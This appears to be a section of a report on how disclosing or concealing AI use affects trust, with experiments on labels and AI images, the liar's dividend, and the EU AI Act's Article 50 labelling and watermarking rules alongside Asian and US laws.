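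The original experiments make several other explanations less likely. One is algorithm aversion, a general distrust of algorithms because they can make mistakes. If that were the only cause, people should trust a person using AI at least as much as AI working alone. They trusted the person less, according to the passage Glessmer quotes. The paper's explanation is that a human who uses AI has an ambiguous role, because nobody can tell who did what. The penalty also appeared when people already knew that AI was involved, so surprise, the main explanation for the effects of the health-post labels, cannot easily explain it alone.

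### Wordings and attitudes

Trust fell even when the researchers softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only helped with proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. This matters for writers such as Jo Tarnawsky, who told Crikey that ChatGPT had mostly checked an article. Readers may give little credit for the distinction between checking a text and writing it, even when it is true, and they may suspect that AI did more than the disclosure says.

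People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalised its users less, though they still penalised them. Being familiar with AI or using it frequently made no detectable difference, which suggests that the penalty will not disappear merely because more people use AI. EGADE Business School calls it "interpersonal hypocrisy" when people criticise others for using AI but use it themselves. However, someone who uses a chatbot for emails can consistently object to a professor who uses one for grading.

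The penalty could fade if people came to regard AI as a normal part of a particular job. Schilke and Reimann argue that nobody questions a person's commitment until something about their work seems unusual. They recommend workplaces where AI use is accepted, but say it is unclear whether the penalty will shrink over time.

### When hiding AI use pays

If admitting AI use is certain to reduce trust, and hiding it reduces trust more but only if people find out, some people will risk hiding it. Writers describe this dilemma in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). Some thought disclosure was necessary because readers might find out anyway. One wanted to disclose but feared that readers would assume the story was "more AI-assisted than it actually is".

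Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, set out the choice mathematically for creators on a platform such as YouTube. In a simplified version, AI content is worth 1 to its maker if the audience never learns about the AI. If the maker discloses it, the content is worth f, a fraction of that. If the maker hides it and someone finds out, a further loss of trust reduces the value to fk. With q as the chance of discovery, the expected value of hiding is

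(1 − q) + q × fk

Hiding pays when this is greater than f, which means when

q < (1 − f) / (1 − fk)

Suppose disclosure reduces the content's value by a fifth (f = 0.8) and concealment, if exposed, reduces what is left by another two-fifths (k = 0.6). Exposed content is then worth 0.48, and disclosure is better when the chance of discovery is above 0.2 ÷ 0.52, or about 38%. At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding is worth about 0.95 on average, compared with 0.8 for disclosure. At 50%, hiding is worth 0.74.

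As in the rough calculation for the health posts, the threshold is the loss from admitting AI use divided by the loss from being found out. We can therefore compare the model with experiments if ratings are a fair guide to what a maker stands to lose. For attitudes to the imaginary insurer, the threshold is 0.90 ÷ 1.27, or 71%. For the health agency, it falls from 36% to about 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.51) if we count only trust in the agency and not the credibility of its posts. The temptation to hide AI use therefore depends mainly on how much the audience minds it when the maker admits it. The 20% penalty for graphic designers matches the example's f of 0.8, although a fall in trust need not mean an equal fall in income.

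The example ignores anything that happens after the first piece of content, as does the full model, in which each creator makes only one. A writer who is exposed may lose readers for later work, and Mia Ballard and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost book deals without anyone proving that they had used AI. If exposure also destroys future income worth L, the threshold becomes

q < (1 − f) / (1 − fk + L)

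With the same f and k, losing the equivalent of one full piece of content (L = 1) lowers the threshold from 38% to 13%. Losing five lowers it to under 4%. An established author therefore has much more reason to admit using AI than someone who can start again under a new pen name.

A platform penalty would work the same way. L. Wu and colleagues include one in their model, along with production costs, the platform's commission and the quality of AI content. In the simplified version, the costs and commission do not affect the choice between hiding and disclosing, because the maker pays them either way.

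In their model, the detection rate is always above 50%, so a creator with the example's values would disclose even without a penalty. That assumption fits a platform that scans every upload better than newspapers or novels, where hardly any of the known AI text has caused a scandal. They also assume that human creators whom the software wrongly flags can clear their names without loss, but the writers accused in 2026 had no such appeal.

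In the full model, creators' choices depend on how their audiences feel about AI. When all three choices occur, creators with the most hostile audiences don't use AI, those with the most tolerant audiences use it and disclose it, and those in between use it and hide it. At a detection rate of 60%, with k = 0.8 and no penalty, a creator who uses AI does better to hide it if disclosure would remove more than about 23% of the content's value.

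In the model, compulsory disclosure always increases transparency but reduces creators' total profit. It benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. When AI is very good, the platform does best by not penalizing creators who hide it, because exposing popular AI content would reduce the platform's income. A platform's commercial interest is therefore a poor guide to whether audiences are being told enough.

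Schilke and Reimann warn that if a rule requires disclosure but nobody enforces it, people who obey will lose trust while those who ignore it keep theirs. They therefore recommend that any such rule be robustly enforced. They had earlier suggested using AI detectors for this, despite the software's limits.

### From managers and professors to media audiences

Readers and listeners usually risk much less than a student who depends on a professor for a grade or an investor who can lose money by trusting the wrong firm. They may also have followed a newspaper or presenter for years, whereas Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their follow-up measured trust in people participants had barely encountered. Familiarity could help a source keep its audience's trust after one admission of AI use, or make concealment feel more personal.

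Their advertising and graphic design experiments come closest to media work. In a separate study, *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested a social media post as well as a work email. Their 547 participants read a text in favour of remote work by someone called "JT", then learned that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had left all the writing to AI. AI involvement made JT seem less trustworthy and less authentic, and made participants less willing to rely on the information. They nevertheless thought it important for people to disclose AI use. These results support the disclosure penalty, but JT was still a stranger, and nobody had accused JT of hiding anything.

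Licenji and Hoxha's review showed that results for news are less consistent. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 readers, only detailed disclosures lowered trust.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), which tested trust with money at stake in two online studies with 1,637 people in total. One player received points worth 10 cents each and chose how many to send to a partner. The researchers tripled this amount, and the partner decided how much to return. Before the player chose, the partner wrote a message to encourage trust, in some cases with an AI tool that suggested how to continue the text.

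In the first study, points sent and stated trust did not differ detectably whether messages were labelled as AI-assisted, labelled as written alone or left unlabelled. The data on points were four times as likely if labels had no effect as if they had one. In the second study, players sent slightly fewer points after AI-assisted messages whether or not a label revealed the AI, so any loss came from the messages themselves. AI also saved the writers time, so they earned more trust per minute of writing.

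This result doesn't refute the thirteen experiments, because the players did not expect much from a stranger's message in a game about money. Accepting a suggested phrase is also a much smaller departure from the norm than having AI write a dismissal letter. But the result shows that a penalty in ratings of imaginary people may not carry over to what people do when their own money is at stake. Most media experiments also rely on ratings.

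Disclosure sometimes increases trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment with research abstracts, readers who were told nothing about AI speculated about who had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and raised trustworthiness, according to the summary in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). Readers also rated human abstracts edited by AI as the clearest. Academics already expect AI in such writing, so the absence of a disclosure may no longer reassure them. Ordinary readers rarely suspect AI, so a disclosure gives most of them a new doubt.

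Nationality may matter too. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the main disclosure experiments it reviews, including the thirteen, used American, Dutch and British samples. Norms about proper work vary between countries, so a penalty that depends on legitimacy should vary too.

The legitimacy explanation also suggests which media scandals should do the most harm. Readers probably care little whether a person wrote a weather report, but they expect a personal essay to come from someone who lived through the events. The larger penalty that Nakano and colleagues found for personal writing fits this. A direct test would expose hidden AI use in both kinds of article from the same newspaper, with no errors or invented people in either. If trust in the paper fell equally in both cases, readers would be reacting mainly to the concealment. If it fell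 much further for the essay, their beliefs about what a human should write would also matter.

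## AI images and trust in news as a whole

Most experiments on disclosure and exposure measured how people rated whoever had used AI. They did not show whether readers switch to other sources, or whether doubt spreads to publishers that have done nothing wrong. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared such spillover before the 2026 American midterm elections, with voters starting to doubt real footage as well as falling for fakes.

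### A photograph and its AI copy

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California. It came from The Conversation, a news site that works with academics. Some participants saw the original news-agency photograph, and the others saw a close copy the researchers made with the image generator DALL·E. Each picture appeared with or without a caption giving its source. Participants then chose whether to ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and only afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

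| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

The differences in newsletter requests could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but a publisher might still care about a smaller one. Ratings of the site's quality also barely differed, except that people who saw the labelled AI image rated the site lower than people who saw the credited photograph.

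Few participants knew where their picture had come from. Nearly half of those who saw a caption naming DALL·E said the image was not AI-generated, although participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. Nearly half of those who saw the uncredited photograph said it was AI-generated, but they may not have doubted it while reading. The question may have suggested the idea to them, and it allowed only "yes" or "no", so anyone who had not noticed had to guess.

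People who thought the picture was AI-generated, rightly or wrongly, were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter. They also rated the site's quality more than half a standard deviation lower.

People who thought their picture was real asked for the newsletter at about the same rate whether they had seen the photograph or the AI copy. Adena and colleagues describe the results as AI images attracting readers when unnoticed and putting them off when recognised, but the first half of that is misleading. They compared the two pictures separately among people who had identified their picture correctly and people who had not. In the correct group, people shown the photograph believed it was real and people shown the copy believed it was AI, while in the other group these beliefs were reversed. Both ten-point effects are therefore the same gap between people who believed they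 saw a photograph and people who believed they saw AI.

The gap may not be causal, because the researchers could not randomly assign beliefs. Someone who already distrusts the news may be quicker to call a picture AI-generated and less likely to want a newsletter. People who recognised the AI image also trusted the researchers less. Adena and colleagues interpret this as distrust spreading from the picture to everyone associated with it, but a generally distrustful person would give the same answers.

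The captions offer a way round this problem, since chance decided who saw them. The AI label raised the share of people who thought the AI image was AI by 5.8 points, and the agency credit lowered it by 4.3 points for the photograph. Newsletter requests rose by 0.2 points with the label and by 2.8 with the credit. If the captions worked only by changing what people believed, the effect of believing that a picture is AI would be

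(0.2 − 2.8) / (5.8 + 4.3) ≈ −0.26

or a fall of 26 points. The margin of error is so wide that it includes a substantial rise. The researchers' version of this calculation for perceived quality did find a fall that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.05). This is the study's best evidence that suspicion of a picture harms trust in the outlet, though a photographer's credit might also make a site look more professional.

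Doubt can also spread within an article. One participant assumed from the caption that AI had written the whole text, but it was a real article.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

The Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, tested how readers respond to learning how hard AI images are to recognise. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report that 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes in February and March 2025. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which pictures were AI-generated. The other showed real news pictures and asked in which countries they were taken.

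Readers answered 88.4% of the geography questions correctly but only 28% of the AI questions. Guessing among the four possible answers would have given 25%. Those who took the AI quiz were then more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 of a standard deviation, and they trusted every outlet in the survey slightly less:

| Outlet | Average trust after the geography quiz (out of 3) | Difference after the AI quiz |
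|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

This fall in trust is spillover, since the quiz contained no accusations against any of these outlets. It is also tiny, with trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung falling by less than 1% and the average fall across outlets about 0.05 of a standard deviation. In an earlier version of the study, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) estimated the average fall at 0.1 of a standard deviation.

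The researchers could match about 6,000 of these participants to their browsing and subscription records. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more than the others did. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and from the sixth day onwards the difference could have been due to chance.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, 1.1 percentage points more of the AI quiz group were still subscribers, or about 35 people in a group of roughly 3,000. About a third fewer had cancelled. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be as small as about 0.3 points or as large as about 2.1. Readers did not say they were willing to pay more for news.

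Readers can trust a newspaper less and still use it more, because they choose between sources. Campante and colleagues model each outlet as a noisy signal of the truth. AI fakes add noise to every outlet, but less to one that checks its pictures. That outlet becomes less reliable than before but more attractive compared with the alternatives.

A simple version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the noise, measured as a variance, is 1 for a careful newspaper and 3 for a careless site, and that readers divide their attention in proportion to 1 / noise. The newspaper gets 75% of their attention. AI fakes then add 2 to the site's noise and 0.5 to the newspaper's, making them 5 and 1.5. Both are now less reliable, but the newspaper's share rises to about 77%. If fakes add an amount D to the site's noise and only a fraction a of that to the newspaper's, the newspaper gains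 whenever

a < newspaper's original noise / site's original noise

which here means whenever a is below one third. A newspaper that keeps out only half of the extra noise would lose readers to the careless site.

The model fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. The newspaper itself offered the quiz, which may have reminded subscribers of what they were paying for. The quiz also did not suggest that the Süddeutsche Zeitung was publishing its own AI images. Readers who learned that it was might have left, so the result is reassuring only for outlets whose readers have no such reason to doubt them.

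The change in attitudes may also have been brief. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample found no detectable effect on concern or trust, though these readers were so loyal that their trust in the newspaper averaged 2.997 out of 3. The team finished a second trial at the newspaper in October 2025, according to the registry entry *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), but the results seem to be unpublished.

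A notice about one article seems to spread less doubt than a general warning. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), some participants read an article about universal basic income that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice made them consider the article less accurate, but it had limited effects on their support for the policy and their concern about misinformation in online news.

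### The replicant effect

People can also lose others' trust merely by seeming to have used AI. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. In the first, they told one group that the hosts had written every profile and another group that an AI system had written them all. Average trust in the hosts was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups.

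A penalty appeared only when the researchers said that some profiles were AI-written and others were not. They called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. For the third experiment, they first asked other people which profiles seemed AI-written. Each of the 208 participants in the final sample then rated five AI-like and five human-like profiles. The averages below follow from the paper's statistical model:

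| What participants heard about the profiles | Trust in hosts with human-like profiles | Trust in hosts with AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote them all | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Some are AI, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Some are AI, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Some are AI, and participants judged which | 69.4 | 66.2 |

The AI-like profiles started slightly ahead of the human-like profiles but fell behind in all three mixed groups, losing 3 to 5 points relative to them.

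In the same study, among the group that judged each profile, trust averaged 78.3 when participants were sure that a human had written the profile and 61.7 when they were sure that AI had. This larger gap has the same weakness as the newsletter gap, because participants who disliked a host may have been more willing to call the profile AI. The loss of 3 to 5 points is a better estimate of how much suspicion lowers trust.

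Distrust did not spread to the hosts who seemed human. Without labels, average trust across all the profiles was about the same as when participants thought hosts had written everything (70.9 and 70.2). It fell to 67.8 only among participants who had to judge each profile. So telling people that some profiles were written by AI mostly moved trust from some hosts to others. The hosts who lost trust had written their own profiles, but in a style that participants associated with AI, such as lists of irrelevant details. Some of the writers accused in 2026 may be in the same position.

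Later research supports the loss of trust that Jakesch and colleagues found better than it supports their condition that the loss occurs in settings that mix AI and human content. Kadoma and colleagues cite studies that found lower trust in chats, online dating and email, but they use "replicant effect" for any loss of trust caused by suspicion of AI. No direct replication of the contrast between all-AI and mixed settings seems to be known. There are also null results, such as *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024).

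Participants in the experiment with health posts found the posts less credible even when every one had an AI label. This arguably still fits the condition that a setting must mix human and AI work, because the participants knew that people write most posts elsewhere. In that sense, hardly any medium is all AI. Dibia describes Amazon as the kind of place where the effect should appear, since shoppers cannot check who wrote a book. But a mixed setting matters only to people who know it is mixed, and most people do not think about AI unless something prompts them.

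### The liar's dividend

Doubt about what is real can help people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

In September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a viral video of someone throwing an object from an upstairs White House window. He answered, "No, that's probably AI," although the press team had already indicated that the video was real, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new "fake news"*. Trump may have been guessing, but he went on to talk about blaming AI if something "really bad" happened. No one seems to have measured whether his answer convinced people.

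Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how people respond when politicians dismiss real scandals as fake. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals involving a politician. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and another blamed political opponents.

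Both versions raised support for the politician when used against written reports, by 0.17 and 0.21 of a standard deviation compared with no reply. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read a report without a reply opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim that it was misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

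Video was harder to dismiss. In three of four tests, trying to dismiss it had no detectable benefit. The exception was a reply blaming opponents, tested in November 2022. Video may have become easier to dismiss as more people have seen convincing fakes.

The liar's dividend may not depend on AI. For written scandals, a plain denial worked about as well as claiming the story was misinformation, so politicians may gain mainly from denying the story. It is also unclear how many people believed the politician's lie. In the last experiment, the share who thought the politician had really made the remarks fell from 44% to about 35%, but the earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear change. Trust in the media as a whole did not fall.

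*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) repeated the test with genuine videos of two American state politicians slurring their words. The 182 participants, mostly German students, read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. After the false claim, they were more inclined to think the video was fake and rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than after the apology.

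The large apparent dividend for video is measured against an apology, which is a poor baseline because it confirms the accusation. The difference combines what the politician gained by lying with what an honest one lost by confessing, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. Much of the rest may be what the honest politician lost by apologizing.

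### Caution and cynicism

Readers can trust news less without becoming worse at judging it. Those who are warrantedly cautious believe fewer false stories but still accept true ones, while cynics doubt both. Average trust falls in either case, so researchers need to ask about true and false stories separately.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues did this in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. They measured truth discrimination, the ability to tell genuine news from false, and deception bias, the tendency to think that news is false. If T is the percentage of true stories that people believe and F the percentage of false ones, a simple version of the first measure is T − F, while average belief is (T + F) / 2. These invented figures show why both are necessary:

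| Reader | True stories believed | False stories believed | Discrimination | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a warning about AI | 70% | 40% | 30 | 55% |
| More cautious afterwards | 70% | 20% | 50 | 45% |
| More cynical afterwards | 50% | 20% | 30 | 35% |

Tulin and colleagues found that information about generative AI made news less believable. On its own, that result fits either of the last two rows. Anyone running a campaign that teaches people about fakes should therefore have to show that people got better at telling real from fake, not just more suspicious.

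By this standard, the British participants did poorly at telling AI images from photographs. Without captions, 45.8% called the AI image AI and 47.2% said the same of the photograph, so their discrimination was slightly below zero. With captions, the share calling the image AI was 8.7 percentage points higher for the AI image than for the photograph. Anyone who rated the site lower because an uncaptioned picture looked artificial was about as likely to be reacting to a real photograph as to an AI image.

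The German survey asked about good and bad sources, not true and false stories. If readers had become more cautious, trust should have fallen most in the outlets that do the least checking. Instead, it fell by similar amounts for all of them, relative to the normal variation in readers' answers, which looks more like cynicism. The scale may partly explain this, since trust in X and TikTok was already near zero and could hardly fall. The browsing records, unlike the survey answers, point more to caution, because they show readers turning to a newspaper with a good reputation.

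General questions about trust in "the media" are the least informative. In the experiment by Grohmann and colleagues, false claims that a video was a deepfake did not lower trust in the media on average, but participants who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less (r = −0.20). Thinking they had seen a fake may have lowered their trust, or they may have called the video fake because they already distrusted the media.

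Another way to distinguish caution from cynicism is to see whether people change their minds when they get better evidence. In September 2026 Lead Stories investigated a claim in a community note on X that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians was fake. Six detection tools classified the original recording as real, and news outlets had covered Gibson's remarks. A cautious viewer who doubted the video would accept it after seeing this evidence, while a cynic would doubt the fact-check too. In one of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the liar's dividend, so at least some of their participants were still open to correction.

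## Laws, platform rules and newsroom norms on disclosure

People who doubt a video can find out whether it is AI-generated only if someone recorded how it was made or is willing to tell them. In most of the cases in the earlier sections, no law required anyone to keep such a record or disclose the use of AI. Between September 2025 and December 2026, new labelling rules took effect in China, South Korea, India, New York, California and the European Union. They differ mainly in who must act: the company that makes the AI tool, the person who publishes the result or the platform that carries it.

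### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed transparency duties on providers and deployers since 2 August 2026. Providers develop AI systems and put them on the market, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. They must mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it. Deployers use such systems in their work and decide what to use them for, as a newspaper or radio station might. They must tell people about deepfakes and some kinds of text. Someone who makes a fake video purely for private fun has neither duty.

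The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, give the fullest account of what this means in practice. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

Under the guidelines, a company is still the deployer when freelancers run an AI system on its behalf and under its control. A broadcaster or platform that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer, and neither is a company that orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI. By this reasoning, the Chicago Sun-Times would probably not have counted as the deployer for the summer reading list it bought, because it did not control the use of AI. The duty to disclose would more plausibly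 have fallen on the freelancer, whom most readers had never heard of.

The law also covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see or hear the output. The guidelines give posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. A literal reading could include a Sydney radio station whose stream Europeans can play, though it seems very unlikely that a European regulator would make this a priority.

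### Marks that software can read

Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text and supply a means of detecting the mark, so a hidden mark that only the company can read does not comply. The duty does not cover source code, very short outputs such as captions, or systems that only help with standard editing or do not change the substance of the user's material. A spelling checker should therefore be exempt. A grammar tool that rewrites whole sentences is a harder case, and several of the writers accused in 2026 blamed or mentioned such tools.

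Article 50 does not prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, is much more specific. Companies that sign it generally have to use two kinds of mark:

- Signed metadata is a record attached to the file that states that AI made or altered the content. A cryptographic signature shows who issued the record and reveals whether anyone has since tampered with it.
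- A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels, that people cannot perceive but software can. It is meant to survive when the metadata is lost.

Plain text is hard to mark because a paragraph copied from a chatbot into a web page has no file to carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. Text watermarks typically work by making the model slightly favour some words over others, which leaves a statistical pattern. Short passages contain too few words for the pattern to show, so the code exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text generated by its Claude models, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

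Signatories must generally offer their detection tools to the public for free. But they may restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and regulators, because text watermarks are less reliable. A reader who suspects a newspaper column is AI-generated may therefore be unable to check it for a watermark and have to rely on commercial detectors such as Pangram, which analyse writing style.

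### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the European Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. Another law firm, Cobalt, says it entered into force on 27 July, which was less than a week before Article 50 began to apply.

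Many people took the Omnibus for a general postponement of the AI Act. It did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, but it made only one change to the timetable of Article 50. Providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August got until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Newer systems had to comply at once, and deployers got no extra time at all. These are the resulting dates:

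| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Deployers label deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers mark the output of systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers mark the output of older systems | 2 December 2026 |

Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. For text, the rule depends on the publication date, so an article that a chatbot wrote in July but was published in September needs a label unless an exception applies.

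The marking duty has applied to most well-known chatbots for only a few days, and the technology is not fully ready. The EU's common technical standards for marking and detection are still being drafted, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

### Deepfakes

The legal definition of "deepfake" covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This is much wider than the everyday meaning of a fake video of a celebrity or politician. Under the guidelines, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

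Whether content counts as a deepfake depends on how it would appear to the audience the deployer could reasonably foresee, including any children or elderly people, regardless of whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone. One of the guidelines' examples of a deepfake is a newspaper podcast in which AI clones the voices of its regular presenters and a guest. An AI voice for a fictional character in an audiobook is not a deepfake, as long as nobody is deceived about who is narrating.

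The deployer has to tell people no later than when they first see or hear the content, in a way they can notice without special software or extra clicks, so the provider's hidden mark does not count as disclosure. Under the code, audio should start with a short spoken notice, repeated at least after interruptions such as advertisements. This is close to what the voice actors in Australia wanted, but the radio code there allows a station to put the notice on its website instead.

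Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still be disclosed, but this can be done in a way that does not spoil the work, for instance in a film's credits or on an exhibition leaflet. "Evidently" is interpreted strictly in the guidelines, so the audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is. AI music in the style of existing artists counts as artistic under the guidelines. The Velvet Sundown's songs might qualify for this lighter rule, but the band's pictures of four invented members are harder to call evident fiction because they were presented as showing real people.

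### Text and the editor's exception

The labelling duty is narrower for text than for pictures. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health, consumer safety or the economy. That includes an AI-generated summary of a story about a town council's decision, or a lifestyle article about how diets affect a disease. The guidelines expressly exclude AI-generated fantasy novels, and the same reasoning would exclude a horror novel such as *Shy Girl*.

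Even text on these subjects needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

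Several of the publishers caught in earlier years would have relied on this exception. CNET and Brown Brothers Media both said editors had checked their AI articles. But CNET's articles contained errors, and one Brown Brothers article still included a chatbot's reply, so a regulator would have had good reason to ask what the checking involved.

If the exception did not apply, CNET's notice behind the byline and Brown Brothers' policy pages would not have been sufficient disclosure, because the guidelines rule out notices that people can easily miss, such as those buried in menus or terms of use.

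The best argument for the exception is that readers depend on someone to check a story and answer for its mistakes, whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. A label would add little protection, and it could mislead readers if they took it to mean that nobody had checked the article. The exception also keeps regulators from having to inspect how newsrooms write, which would threaten press freedom.

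An objection to Europe's labelling exemption for editor-reviewed text is that it leaves out readers who care about authorship, such as the critics of the AI-assisted opinion columns of 2026. Editors at established newspapers handled those columns, so most would probably have needed no label in Europe. The review is also hard for outsiders to verify, because under the code publishers do not have to document it for each article, and established media companies can rely on their existing procedures. Publishers who expect a label to reduce trust in them therefore have a reason to describe a quick glance as a review.

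The exception does improve those incentives in one way, because a publisher that wants to avoid the label has to pay someone to check the facts. But Article 50 does not forbid invented bylines. A site could have an editor check an AI article properly, publish it under the name of an invented NASA engineer, and still comply with Article 50, though it might break consumer law.

### Penalties and signatories

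The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A technology company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a website with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Some Chinese reports gave the maximum as 7%, but 凤凰网科技 points out that this figure applies to the Act's prohibitions. Jarovsky (2026) also explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that one of these prohibitions, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on the same day as the delayed marking duty.

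National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October 2026 and was reportedly the first such national body to be fully set up. If that is right, the duty to label deepfakes had applied for almost three months before any such office was running.

Companies can comply without signing the code, but signing makes it easier to show that they do. The Commission and a board of national representatives have accepted the code as adequate, and a company that chooses another method has to show that it works equally well. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, which supplied the voice software for the Sydney station, is not on the list, but Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act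 Code of Practice on Transparency*, names it as a partner for SynthID, Google's watermark. Google and Meta signed while publicly questioning the wider labelling rules, according to PPC Land.

The part for deployers has 192 signatories, including Lufthansa, Bulgari and the picture agency Getty Images. Few are news publishers, and most of those are Lithuanian sites, such as Delfi and 15min, or Greek ones. Other publishers may see little reason to sign because they can use the editor's exception for text. They would still have to label a cloned voice or a realistic AI picture.

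### Laws in Asia and the United States

The other laws also cover hidden marks, but they assign the duties differently from the EU's. The table gives the main provisions as enacted, with California's dates as amended in October 2025.

| Place and starting date | Who must act | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, check uploads, declare AI content | Set by other laws |
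| South Korea, 22 January 2026 | Companies offering AI products and services | Tell users about generative AI and label its output, with clear notice for deepfakes | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
| India, 20 February 2026 | AI tools and social media platforms | Label realistic synthetic audio and visuals, embed metadata, collect and check users' declarations | Possible loss of immunity for what users post |
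| New York, 9 June 2026 | Makers of advertisements | Disclose AI performers conspicuously | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| California, 2 August 2026 | AI tools with over a million monthly users | Embed hidden marks, offer a visible label and a free detector | $5,000 per violation per day |

China's labelling measures are the broadest of these. They cover text as well as sound and pictures, and have no general exception for work that an editor has checked. They also require platforms to check for AI content themselves. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds AI metadata in the upload, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no metadata but the user declares AI use, and as suspected if there is neither but it detects other traces of AI. Detection catches some people who would not admit to using AI, but its errors put an official-looking "suspected" label on human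 work. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires disclosure from the companies that supply AI products and services. A newspaper or film studio that uses such a tool to make its own work generally counts as a user under the law and does not have to label the result. The law would require a voice-cloning company to mark its output, but would not have required a station like CADA to tell its listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

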